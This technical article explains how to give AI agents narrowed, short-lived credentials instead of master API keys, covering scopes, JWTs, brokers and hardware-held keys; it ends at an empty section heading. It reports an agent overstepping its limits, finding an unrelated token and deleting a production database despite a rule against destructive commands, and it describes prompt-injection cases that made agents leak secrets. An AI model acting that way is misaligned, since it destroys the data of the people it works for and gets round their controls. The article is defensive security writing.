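# Narrowed credentials for AI agents, derived from a master API key

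## API keys, scopes and derived tokens

An application programming interface (API) is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. A service that charges for its API, or keeps private data behind it, needs to know which account each request comes from. A common way to identify the account is an API key, a long random string that the vendor generates for the account and the customer's program sends with every request. The vendor looks up the key to find the account, then acts on the request. Many vendors give each account a master key, which allows a program to do all, or nearly all, of what the account's owner can do.

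An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which outside services to call. It needs credentials for those services, and developers often give it the master key because that is the one they have. They can instead use the master key to create a derived token, which is a narrower, short-lived credential, and give the agent that.

A merchant might run several shops on one commerce platform, with a single master key for the account. The key can read and change orders, issue refunds and read customer records. If the merchant wants an agent to summarise last week's orders for shop 17, the agent needs permission to read orders in that shop only, for a few minutes.

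An API key is a bearer credential, which means it works for whoever holds it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any possessor can use in any way that any other possessor can, without proving that they also hold a cryptographic key. Jones and Hardt wrote for OAuth, a family of standards for giving programs limited access to a user's data, but their method covers bearer tokens from any source. The client puts the token in a header line of the web request, after the word "Bearer", and nothing in the line ties the token to the sender. A copy from a log file therefore works as well as the original, which is why Jones and Hardt advise against putting tokens in web addresses, which servers are very likely to log.

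A scope is a named permission attached to a credential. The merchant's master key has four: `orders:read`, `orders:write`, `refunds:write` and `customers:read`. In OAuth, as Jones and Hardt specify it, scope values are case-sensitive strings with no central registry. The server that issues the tokens defines them, so `orders:read` may include customers' home addresses at one vendor but not at another. When a request needs more than the token allows, the vendor's server should refuse it with status 403 and the error code `insufficient_scope`. This refusal does not depend on the agent behaving well.

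### What an agent does with a credential

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, treats an agent that reaches outside services as a client application like any other. The agent's tools are often wrappers around ordinary web APIs, each with a description of what the tool does and what inputs it takes. The model reads the descriptions and writes the name of a tool and its arguments, for instance `list_orders` with shop 17 and two dates. Conventional code then turns that text into a web request, attaches the credential, sends the request and returns the reply to the model as text. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for connecting models to tools and data. MCP's initial design had no authentication, and in October 2025 South still found that MCP servers often relied on custom code to log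 in to the platforms behind them.

Unlike older clients, an agent makes requests that nobody has written down in advance. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that the plan is often incomplete when the user grants authority, and that different routes to the same goal can touch different resources. They also distinguish the tools an agent can invoke from the actions it has authority to take. If a developer deletes the refund tool from the agent's list, the key still permits refunds, and an agent that can run its own code may be able to call the refund API directly.

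In a prompt injection attack, a model follows instructions contained in text it was only meant to process. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. Current language models enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, and David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully fix this vulnerability.

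A confused deputy is a program that misuses its own authority because a less privileged party induces it to. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare that was allowed to write files in its home directory so that it could record usage statistics. A user told it to write debugging output to the billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records because it had no way to separate its own authority from the user's.

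David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". If an attacker can steer the model, the worst case is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. A narrower token limits that damage, but it doesn't make a prompt injection less likely to succeed. Suppose a merchant's agent summarizes shop 17's orders, and a customer types an instruction into the delivery note of an order. If the agent's tools use the master key, the customer could at worst obtain refunds and other people's records. If they use a token that can only read shop 17's orders, the customer could at worst corrupt the summary or, if the agent can send data outside, leak those orders.

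*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026), an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), treats excess authority and the confused deputy as distinct problems. Narrowing the token addresses excess authority. The confused deputy problem goes away only if the token also names the thing to act on and the agent acts under that token alone. An agent that holds the shop 17 token but still has the master key is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler.

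### Least privilege and capabilities

Under the principle of least privilege, a program should hold only the authority its job requires. The principle goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their main reason for it was to limit the harm a program can do when it goes wrong, whether or not anyone is attacking it.

The idea of carrying authority in a token is older still. According to the history *Early Capability Architectures*, Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, in a design for a hypothetical operating system. Each computation had a list of capabilities, and each entry identified one object and what the computation could do with it. Saltzer and Schroeder later defined a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter's right to the object it names. In the 1966 design, the operating system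 maintained the list, so a program could not give itself more authority by changing an entry. A token that its user holds and sends over the internet lacks this protection, so it must be made unforgeable in some other way.

### How a verifier checks a token

The verifier is the service that checks a token and its limits before acting on a request. Jones and Hardt describe two ways to make this check reliable. The token can be a reference, a string too random to guess, which the verifier uses to look up a record of what the holder may do. Ordinary API keys work this way. The token can also contain the limits itself, in which case the issuer has to protect them from changes by the holder. The issuer can use a keyed hash or a digital signature for this, and the two differ in who must hold which key.

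A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. A keyed hash mixes a secret into the calculation, so that only someone with the secret can produce the right output, called a tag. The usual construction is HMAC, from Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti (1997), in *HMAC*:

HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

Here H is the hash function, K is the secret key padded to a set length, and m is the message. ipad and opad are two fixed strings, ⊕ is bitwise exclusive-or, and ‖ joins strings end to end. The verifier repeats the calculation with its own copy of K and compares the tags. A match shows that somebody holding K made the tag and that the message has not changed since. For a hash with 128-bit output, the best forgery attack known to Krawczyk and colleagues needed about 2⁶⁴ messages tagged under the same key, or 250,000 years of traffic on a one-gigabit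 link.

The same key both makes and checks tags, so every service that can verify a token can also create one. IETF's *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), another draft proposal, names this as a limit of macaroons, a token format built on HMAC. It matters little to a vendor that issues and checks tokens in one place, but a good deal once several companies have to check the same token.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the signer keeps the private key secret and can share the public key with anyone. Only the private key can produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature shows which key signed the data and that nobody has altered the data since. The recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence, which wouldn't work with an HMAC tag because the recipient could have made the tag.

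A JSON Web Token (JWT) is a common container for limits protected in either way. Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, define it as a set of claims, which are name and value pairs written in the text format JSON. In its signed form a JWT has three parts with full stops between them: a header that names the algorithm, the claims, and an HMAC tag or digital signature computed over both. Some claim names have standard meanings, among them `exp` for the expiry time and `aud` for the service that should accept the token. The claims in a token for the merchant's agent might look like this, with the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970:

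`{"aud": "orders-api", "exp": 1796472900, "scope": "orders:read", "shop": 17}`

If the agent changes 17 to 18, the tag or signature no longer matches and the verifier rejects the token. The agent can still read the claims because this form encodes them but does not encrypt them.

Two provisions of the JWT standard can cause problems for people who use it to narrow credentials. The standard permits unsecured tokens, which have no tag or signature, so a verifier has to reject tokens without one. It also requires software to ignore any claim it does not recognize, unless the application specifies otherwise. The `shop` claim above therefore restricts nothing, even in a signed token, unless the vendor's server is programmed to enforce it.

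The holder of an ordinary JWT cannot narrow it alone, because removing a scope invalidates the signature just as adding one does. The agent has to ask the issuer for a token with fewer scopes.

### The subset rule

Making a credential with the same authority as its parent, or less, is called attenuation. The parent may be a master key or an already narrowed token. The rule for the child is that its operations, its resources and its lifetime must each lie within the parent's. For the merchant's agent, the comparison looks like this:

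| | Parent: the master key | Child: the agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | `orders:read`, `orders:write`, `refunds:write`, `customers:read` | `orders:read` |
| Resources | every shop on the account | shop 17 |
| Lifetime | until the merchant revokes the key | 15 minutes |

A child token must stay within its parent's limits in every row, and a stricter limit in one row does not make up for a looser one in another. If the parent expires in ten minutes, a child that lasts fifteen breaks the rule, however few scopes it has. The limits can be equal, so an exact copy of the parent obeys the rule, though it doesn't narrow access.

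Niyikiza gives the rule a compact form. Let C(T) be the set of all pairs of a tool and its arguments that token T permits. Then

C(child) ⊆ C(parent)

and, as a separate condition, the child must expire no later than the parent. Working with pairs is safer than comparing the rows one at a time. Suppose a parent token may read orders in shop 17 and change orders in shop 18. A child that may change orders in shop 17 has an operation from the parent's list and a shop from the parent's list, so a careless row-by-row check would pass it. Yet the parent never had that power. The pair is missing from C(parent), and the check on pairs catches it.

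The rule applies to every token in a chain. If the merchant's agent hands part of the job to a second agent after ten minutes, the second agent's token can last five minutes at most, and no later token can regain the power to issue refunds. But the rule does not ensure that a token is narrow enough for its task. The agent's token gives access to every order that shop 17 has ever taken, although the task concerns only one week.

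### Three things called a "scoped key"

Developers use "scoped key" for three different kinds of credential. Often it means a new key that the vendor creates and stores in its database with a list of permissions. This key has no mathematical link to the master key. The term can also mean a token derived cryptographically from a parent, which contains its own limits and lets the verifier detect any attempt to loosen them. Or it can mean a stand-in that works only at a broker, a service that holds the real key and swaps it in before forwarding the call.

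For a key that the vendor stores, the subset rule holds only as far as the vendor's code applies it when somebody creates the key, whereas for a derived token, the token's design or the verifier's check has to guarantee it. Zhou and Zhang likewise distinguish tokens that carry their own limits from designs in which an intermediary keeps the credential. With a broker, the vendor still receives the master key with all four scopes, so only the broker's rules prevent the agent from issuing a refund.

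## Keeping the master key out of the agent's reach

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent was running in Cursor, an AI code editor, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in the staging environment, where developers try out changes, and deleted a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, to fix it. The volume held the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a machine-written entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents.

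The agent had no credential for deleting volumes, so it searched for one and found a Railway API token in a file unrelated to its task. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote that his team had created the token to add and remove custom domains. In his account, quoted in The Daily WTF's *empty pockets*, Railway never warned the team that the token had "blanket authority across the entire Railway GraphQL API", and they would not have stored it if they had known. Crane also complained that the API would delete a volume without human confirmation, and that tokens for Railway's command-line tool worked across all environments.

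Railway describes the token differently. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog, Abdelwahab lists four ways to authenticate. An account token covers every workspace its owner belongs to. A workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one project or a single environment inside it. OAuth lets a user grant specific permissions to outside apps. PocketOS had an account token, the broadest of these. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's interface did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required.

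Both accounts can be true, since a customer could create the broadest token without knowing that narrower ones existed. But a narrower token might not have saved the database. Railway's token levels limit how much of an account a token covers, not whether it can read or delete. PocketOS wanted its token for managing domains, presumably those of its live services, so it would have needed one for the production environment, which would still have covered the production volume.

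Crane said that Railway could not tell him for more than 30 hours whether it could recover the data. The deletion had made newer backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup, which left its customers with significant gaps. Railway, which keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, later recovered the database with all the customer's data, according to Abdelwahab. It also changed its API, which used to delete volumes at once. Customers now have 48 hours to undo a deletion made through the API, as they already did in the dashboard, and Railway delays the deletion of backups as well. The delay helps against deletion, but not when an agent reads and leaks private data.

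The agent had instructions about dangerous commands. In a later reply to Crane, it quoted a rule against running destructive commands in git, the version control tool, unless the user asks for them. The agent deleted the volume through a web request, which the rule didn't cover. A broader rule would still have been only text in a prompt. Railway's server accepted the request because the token was valid.

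### Where an agent can find a key

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi et al., 2026) describes how the exposure of a key starts with an ordinary act, such as pasting it into a chat or writing it into a tool's settings. Software then copies the key into conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages, all before any attack has taken place. Later, a prompt injection or a simple model error can cause the agent to disclose or misuse the key.

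For the merchant's agent, the places to check are these:

| Place | How the master key gets there | How the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and conversation | The merchant pastes it into the chat, or a developer writes it into the standing instructions | It is part of the model's input |
| Environment variables | A developer sets it there so that the agent's tools can log in | Programs that the agent starts usually inherit the variables and can print them |
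| Files | A developer saves it in code, a notebook or a settings file | The agent opens or searches the file |
| Logs | A tool records whole requests, including the header with the key | The agent reads the log to find out why a call failed |
| Tool errors | A failed call returns a message that repeats the request | The tool passes the message to the model as text |
| Memory | The agent saves notes from a session in which the key appeared | A later session loads the notes |

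Developers often keep keys out of their code by putting them in environment variables, which are named values that an operating system passes to a program when it starts. This prevents a key from being published with the code, but it does not protect the key from an agent that can run commands in the same environment.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) compares five incidents from 2025 and 2026. In one, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, that collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines and used AI tools already installed there to help search for them. In another, instructions in the title of a proposed code change led coding agents to leak secrets from their own environment. In a third, a malicious post in a public GitHub repository caused an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. The agent could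 do this without disclosing its token because that one token covered every repository the user could reach.

Keys are often kept where they are easy to read. Ganesan cites the security company Astrix, which counted 5,205 open-source servers for MCP, the format that connects models to tools. Of these, 88% need credentials and 53% rely on static keys or personal tokens, while only 8.5% use OAuth. Another company, GitGuardian, found 24,008 secrets in MCP settings files on public GitHub pages, and 2,117 of them were valid.

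### A narrow token next to its parent

A derived token achieves little if the agent can also read the key it came from. The software security company Endor Labs is a useful example because it enforces the limits on its derived tokens well but leaves the parent key close to the agent.

Endor Labs' command-line tool, `endorctl`, has a mode for agents. In this mode, the tool reads the user's ordinary credentials, usually an API key in two environment variables, and exchanges them with Endor Labs for a read-only token that lasts one hour. It saves the token in a file that only the user's account can open, then uses it to send the agent's request. Endor Labs' server rejects the request if it would create, change or delete anything.

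The documentation's claim that the agent never sees the user's raw credentials is true if the agent only ever calls this mode. But the agent runs inside the user's coding assistant, normally under the user's own account, and the documented setup doesn't hide the environment variables from it. The agent could also run the ordinary command, `endorctl api`, which uses the same credentials without exchanging them first, and do whatever the user's key allows. The restriction on the token file doesn't stop the agent either, because an agent running under the user's account has the user's file permissions.

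The one-hour limit doesn't constrain an agent that still has access to the parent key, because `endorctl` replaces an expired token automatically. It does constrain a thief who has copied the token to another machine. Endor Labs also won't exchange a browser or single sign-on session for one of these tokens, so a user who normally signs in that way must create an API key for the agent. This may put a long-lived secret on a machine that didn't have one. Automated build systems can avoid this because Endor Labs accepts their temporary credentials.

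The arrangement still prevents many accidents, because an agent that uses the tool as intended cannot delete anything, even if it badly misunderstands its task. But the agent at PocketOS used credentials other than those it had for its task.

The merchant can prevent this by exchanging the master key for the token somewhere the agent has no access. A small program, running under a separate user account or on a separate machine, could read the master key and use it to get the 15-minute token for shop 17. The program would then start the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and variables, and pass in only that token. This separation is equally important whether the vendor's server or the merchant's program derives the token.

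### How a broker handles a request

A broker takes the separation further by keeping the real credential permanently and making or authorising calls for the agent. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) describes a detailed design. It is a draft submitted to the IETF in March 2026, so it is a proposal rather than a standard, and this version expired on 30 September after the usual six months.

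The design keeps keys in an encrypted store, called a vault, behind two services. A policy service grants or denies requests without access to the keys, and a separate delivery service can fetch keys but has no role in granting requests. An attacker who takes over the policy service can approve requests but does not obtain the keys.

If the merchant's platform accepts only master keys, a request would go like this:

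1. The agent sends the policy service a signed request to list orders in shop 17, with the scope `orders:read`, for 60 seconds. It adds a short reason, such as "weekly order summary". A separate identity system has already given the agent a short-lived certificate, which shows the policy service which agent signed.
2. The policy service compares the request with the merchant's rules and with the agent's past behaviour. It can approve the request, refuse it or narrow it. Low-risk requests pass automatically. Others wait for a person, and Hartman's default is to refuse them after five minutes without an answer.
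3. The delivery service receives the signed approval and gives the agent a short-lived stand-in for the key. The stand-in works only at the broker.
4. The agent sends its call to the broker with the stand-in attached. The broker checks it, puts the master key in its place, forwards the request to the platform and returns the reply.
5. The broker records the request, the decision, the stand-in and its use in a log to which it can add entries but from which it can't remove them. If the log is unavailable, the broker issues no credentials.

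Hartman does not allow the policy service to use the agent's stated reason in its decision, because an attacker who controls the agent could write a persuasive one. The reason is logged only for investigators.

The stand-in can also require proof of possession, a check that the sender holds a private key tied to the stand-in. In Hartman's design, the agent generates a new key pair, gives the broker the public key, and signs every call with the private key. Someone who copies the stand-in from a log can't use it without the private key. An attacker who can read the agent's memory may get both, and then the check doesn't help.

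Where a vendor can issue short-lived tokens, as Amazon, Google and GitHub can, Hartman prefers a different kind of broker to this proxy. It uses the real key to obtain a token and passes it to the agent, which then calls the vendor directly. This avoids routing every call through the broker, and the vendor's server enforces the limits, but the agent briefly holds a real credential. A proxy isolates the key better, but it is slower, stops all the agent's work if it fails, and has to handle the request format of every service behind it.

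### When a vendor offers only one all-powerful key

Some vendors issue only one kind of key, which can do everything. The customer can't derive a narrower token from it, because the vendor's server would have to recognise the new token and enforce its limits. A server that only looks up keys in a database will treat an altered key as an unknown one. The only way to give an agent less than full authority over such a service is to route its requests through a proxy, which holds the master key and applies the limits before forwarding each request to the vendor.

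For old systems, Hartman also describes giving the agent the real key and revoking it when the task ends, but he discourages this. The agent has full authority in the meantime, and if the revocation fails, the key stays live indefinitely.

The proxy's rules have to be as precise as the scopes the vendor didn't provide. For the merchant, a rule might allow requests that read the order list with the shop set to 17 and refuse everything else. On many web APIs, the proxy can apply such a rule by checking the request's address and method, which is GET for reading and POST or DELETE for changes. That isn't enough for Railway's API, which uses GraphQL, a query language in which a client typically sends every request to one address and puts the operation in the body. The PocketOS agent deleted the volume with a POST request to that address, and a harmless query could have used the same address and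 method, so a proxy would have had to parse the body to see `volumeDelete`. A list of permitted operations is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because the vendor may add operations that the list of forbidden ones doesn't cover.

The proxy also has to attach the key only to requests to the vendor's own address. Otherwise an attacker could get the agent to request a page on the attacker's server, and the proxy would send the key there.

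None of this works if the agent can find another copy of the key. A broker at PocketOS would have changed nothing if the domain token had stayed in its file and the agent could still connect to Railway directly. Hartman therefore says that the agent must have no access to the vault or to any files that hold credentials, and that network rules should block direct connections from the agent to the services behind the broker. With those rules, a token that the agent found on disk would have been useless, because its request could not have reached Railway's API. Hartman also suggests watching the vendor's logs for calls that the broker didn't make. He admits that the network rules are hard to apply on shared development machines without containers, which isolate programs from each other.

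### Keys that stay in hardware

Even behind a broker, an API key leaves the vault on every call, because the vendor has to receive the key to check it. The owner of a private signing key can instead prove they hold it by signing a message, and a chip can do the signing without releasing the key.

Passkeys already work this way for people who sign in to websites. A phone or laptop creates a separate pair of keys for each site and keeps the private one, often in secure hardware. The browser supplies the site's address, so a fake site can't obtain a signature that the real one will accept. But a person must approve each use of a passkey, so passkeys don't suit an agent working alone.

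Ganesan's proposed Agent Authenticator adapts passkeys to agents. It is a background program, separate from the agent, that uses a security chip such as a laptop's trusted platform module or Apple's Secure Enclave. If the merchant's platform supported the design, the authenticator would create a key pair for that platform alone, and the platform would store the public key. The merchant would then use their own passkey to sign a mandate, a statement of what the agent may do. The mandate could allow the agent to read shop 17's orders until a certain date and require fresh approval for any refund.

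When the agent needed the orders, the platform would send a random challenge. The authenticator would check the request against the mandate and have the chip sign a record that includes the challenge, the action and the platform's address. The software running the agent would take this address from the live connection, so the model could not influence it. After checking the signature, the platform would issue a short-lived token tied to the agent's key. There would be no master key for the merchant to paste into a chat or leave in a file.

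Ganesan has not built the full system. From an informal reading of the incident reports, he judges that it would have blocked three of his five incidents and contained the other two. He also notes that the hardware stops malware from copying the key, but most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature. The authenticator is meant to refuse programs it did not launch, but an attacker with administrator rights could defeat that check.

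The design also needs the vendor's cooperation. A security chip can protect an ordinary API key in storage, but something must still take the key out to send it. For services that accept only API keys, Ganesan falls back on a broker.

### Testing a vault from the inside

There is little evidence on how well brokers isolate keys in practice. On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues ran a small test of Corvic Security Vault, a product of their employer, Corvic AI. An agent that uses this vault receives only the name of a connector, a stored record of one outside service and how to log in to it. The vault adds the credential to the request after the request leaves the agent's code.

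Two fixed sets of checks were run from inside the sandbox where agents' code runs. The first run had access only to a connector for FRED, a database of economic statistics run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and the second only to a connector for GitHub. The expected result of every check was written down in advance. The checks included calls that should succeed, because a sandbox with no network connection would otherwise have passed every test for leaks.

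They scored 16 probes in seven areas. Five probes tested whether the vault attached the credential only for the right host. Another five areas had two probes each: the process environment, the file system, disclosure to other sites, whether the calling code could see the credential, and the cloud provider's metadata service, from which a program can sometimes obtain credentials for the machine itself. The last probe tested whether an authorised call worked.

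All 16 tests gave the expected security result. GitHub accepted a call and returned the account's identity, although the calling code supplied no credential. None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables matched known credential patterns, and none of 12 common credential files existed. Responses from three sites that echo requests showed no sign of the key. OpenAI's API, tested as an unrelated service, replied that the request had no authentication. Requests to both metadata addresses timed out.

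The call to FRED failed because the vault had stored the key for use in a header, while FRED requires it as part of the web address. FRED returned a missing-key error. Kenney and colleagues count this as a functional failure with a secure outcome, and scored it separately from the 16 probes. It weakens the first run as evidence, because the file system and metadata checks all belong to that run, which did not establish that the vault could supply a working credential. Only the GitHub run combined a successful login with a search for leaks.

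The authors acknowledge other limits. They chose the probes by hand and did not repeat them to measure variation. They did not test redirects from one site to another, or a permitted site that an attacker had taken over. Their pattern search could have missed credentials in an unfamiliar format. They did not check the vault's encryption, the separation between customers or the completeness of its logs. They also did not run prompt injections against an agent using the vault, which they name as the most valuable next step.

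They also scored eight threats before and after the use of a vault (25 is the worst score). The scores are their own judgments, not measurements, but the pattern makes sense. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt falls from 25 to 4, and for a key discovered in the running environment from 20 to 4. Indirect prompt injection falls only to 12. A connector with too many permissions falls from 20 to 15, the smallest reduction among the serious threats, because the vault doesn't change the key's permissions.

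### The risk of keeping many keys in one place

The main objection to the design is that a broker serving many agents holds many keys, and an attacker who breaks into it may get all of them. Events in the autumn of 2026 somewhat strengthened this objection.

In October 2026, a breach of the Console of OpenCode, an AI coding tool, may have exposed users' API keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models (Poireault, *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, 19 October 2026). OpenCode said the keys may have belonged to 1.4% of Console users, and revocation notices followed (The Hacker News, *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys*, 2026). The affected users had trusted one service with keys from several providers, so a single breach could expose all of them.

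Attackers are also looking for such stores. In November, CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, reported on AI agents that criminals were using in their campaigns. Between 3 October and 5 November, these agents had sent Amazon's decoy servers requests that included their working memory. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026), which summarises Amazon's findings, describes a campaign in which attackers sought AI gateways, proxies that hold a company's keys for several AI providers, and collected the keys that still worked. They used stolen keys to pay for the models that ran the search. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* notes that the evidence comes from decoys, not victims, so it shows more about what the attackers wanted than how much they got.

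Many gateways are poorly protected. The security company Wiz found 3,074 exposed installations of LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, and 294 of them accepted the example administrator key (*Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin*, The Hacker News, 2026). Even a carefully designed broker is no help if the company that installs it never changes the default key.

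LiteLLM's own developers made a different mistake, which Martin (2026) describes in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. In May they accidentally published a settings file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. They removed the file but did not revoke the key. In October an attacker used the key to get into the tool and take a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories, far more access than most single tasks would need. The attacker then distributed a version of LiteLLM that stole credentials. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of it.

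Without a broker, the keys sit in settings files and environment variables on many machines, where the agent and any malicious program running under the same account can read them. The Nx attackers collected more than two thousand credentials this way without breaking into any central store. A breach of a shared broker does more damage than a breach of one laptop, but one service should be easier to guard well than a thousand laptops. Individual incidents aren't enough to determine which arrangement loses more keys overall.

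The objection also applies less to a private broker, which a merchant can run for its own keys alone and keep unreachable from the internet. A thief who broke into it would get one merchant's keys, while a breach of a hosted service can expose those of many customers. Hartman intends his design to work on a single workstation as well as in a large company. A private broker on the same computer as the agent still needs its own user account or container, or the agent may be able to read the vault.

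Splitting the broker into separate services reduces the danger but can't remove it. Hartman gives a compromise of the delivery service his highest severity rating because that service must handle real keys. He proposes that it erase each key from memory immediately after minting a token, which still leaves a brief exposure that he calls irreducible. When the broker works as a proxy, it needs the real key again for every call.

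A broker can also help detect misuse. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* describes a theft from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that went unnoticed for weeks. METR wasn't paying for its use of the models, so no bill revealed the theft, and at the time it had no way to put a spending limit on its keys. A broker that counts every call can set its own limit and raise an alarm when an agent reaches it. This works only if the thief has stolen a stand-in, because someone with the real key can call the provider directly without the broker recording anything.

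The most effective way to limit the damage from a breach of the broker is to store less powerful keys in it. If the platform lets the merchant create a key that can only read orders, the broker should hold that key and the master key should stay offline. A breach would still expose orders, but the thief couldn't issue refunds or change anything. The broker needs the master key only when the vendor offers nothing narrower, and that is when a private broker with strict rules is most necessary.

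## Choosing the permissions an agent gets

The permissions an agent needs depend on how it plans to do the task. To summarise last week's orders for shop 17, the agent could read the order list and add up the totals. It could also look up every buyer to see how many were new, or send the orders to an outside analysis service. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may need every permission it requests for an intrusive plan, even though another plan would have done the job without them. They would compare the plans that give a good enough result and prefer one that fits within the authority already granted. Agents don't reliably do this on their own. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time when a less powerful one would have been enough.

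### From a task to a permission list

Suppose the merchant decides that the order list is enough. "Last week" still needs a definition. On Saturday 5 December 2026, it could mean the past seven days or the calendar week from Monday 23 to Sunday 29 November, and the merchant picks the calendar week. Shop 17 takes about 600 orders a week and the platform returns 100 at a time, so the agent needs six requests, and a limit of 20 requests leaves room for retries.

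| | What the task needs | What a hurried developer grants |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | `orders:read` | `orders:read`, `orders:write`, `customers:read` |
| Resources | shop 17 | every shop on the account |
| Argument values | orders from 23 to 29 November; only the order number, date, products, total and status | any date, every field |
| Calls and spending | 20 requests, no spending | no limit |
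| Lifetime | 15 minutes | 90 days |

The hurried developer has a reason for each addition. The agent might later have to correct an order, the summary might name the best customers, and the other shops will need the same report next week. The resulting token is still safer than the master key because it can't issue refunds. But an attacker who succeeds with a prompt injection could use it to change orders and copy customer records in every shop for three months.

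The limit on fields protects privacy and also removes one route for prompt injection. If the platform leaves delivery notes out of its replies, the agent never reads any instructions that customers have hidden in those notes. Most other limits on a token only reduce the damage an injection can do.

A list can also be too short. *Visual Authority Drift* (2026) sorts permission choices into minimum, broad and deny, and counts denying access that the task requires as a failure of least privilege, not as extra caution. A task with several groups of permissions needs the minimum in every group. If the merchant allowed only five requests, the summary would miss about a hundred orders, perhaps without anyone noticing.

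A fifteen-minute token also stays usable for thirteen minutes after an agent finishes a two-minute task. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a system called PORTICO that revokes each permission as soon as the subtask that needed it ends.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes converting a user's instructions from ordinary language into structured permissions that software can enforce and people can audit. The merchant's list could become these claims in a token:

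`{"scope": "orders:read", "shop": 17, "from": "2026-11-23", "to": "2026-11-29", "fields": ["id", "date", "products", "total", "status"], "max_calls": 20, "exp": 1796472900}`

Each claim restricts the agent only if some verifier enforces it. The platform can enforce the shop and date limits by comparing the token with the request. To enforce the field limit, it has to remove all other fields from its reply. The limit on calls is harder to enforce because a signed token doesn't change when it is used, so somebody has to keep a count outside the token.

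That count has to cover every agent working on the task. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that is allowed to buy one item and passes the job to two other agents, each also allowed to buy one. Both stay within their limits, and the user gets two items. To prevent this, the system has to check the remaining quantity and reserve it in a single step before each purchase. A retry can cause the same problem, since a purchase that seemed to time out may have gone through.

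### What the vendor's scopes can express

If the platform enforces only scopes, the merchant can restrict the agent's token to `orders:read` but not much further. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that a scope names a kind of operation, such as listing contacts or starting a transfer, while a task implies an operation on particular things. The server therefore treats reading last week's orders the same as reading every order since the shop opened. The merchant can enforce the missing limits in a proxy, but the vendor won't enforce them.

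A developer's options depend on which permissions the vendor offers. Railway, whose token the agent at PocketOS misused, advises developers to choose the narrowest token that does the job, but they can't make its account, workspace or project tokens read-only. In August 2026 a customer posting as dimau asked for a read-only token in a post on the company's forum, *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, because an agent might delete production data. The accepted answer said that Railway had none and recommended telling the agent to ask for permission before doing anything destructive, which leaves the decision to the model.

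Railway customers can partly work around this. Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* lists a `project:viewer` scope, which gives an outside app a viewer's access to the projects that the user selects. This is the closest Railway comes to a read-only credential, but the customer has to set up an OAuth app to get one. A reply to mariocodesforfun in *API Token Read Only Access* suggests inviting a second user with a lesser role and creating the agent's token from that account, since tokens should inherit their user's role. Neither option would have suited PocketOS, which needed permission to change domains and nothing else.

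Other vendors divide permissions more finely. Cloudflare (2026) has a permission that lets a token end users' sessions without letting it change the organisation's other settings, and it has separate permissions for reading and changing user groups. Upstash, which delivers messages between programs, has a read-only token that customers can share with AI agents. Upstash warns that this token still exposes logs and messages, and lets customers hide sensitive fields in the logs.

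With finer scopes, a task may have no single smallest set of permissions. Suppose the merchant's platform had one scope for orders, including addresses, and another for sales reports, including profit margins. Either would be enough for a summary of sales, and neither contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) finds such ties for 29.8–33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft 365, and for 3.2% of tasks on Google's services. The tied sets always permit different operations, so somebody has to judge which set's unneeded permissions would be less harmful. Microsoft's sensitivity scale is a poor guide, since it gives the same level to one grant that reaches 355 endpoints and another that reaches 11.

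### Computing the smallest set of scopes

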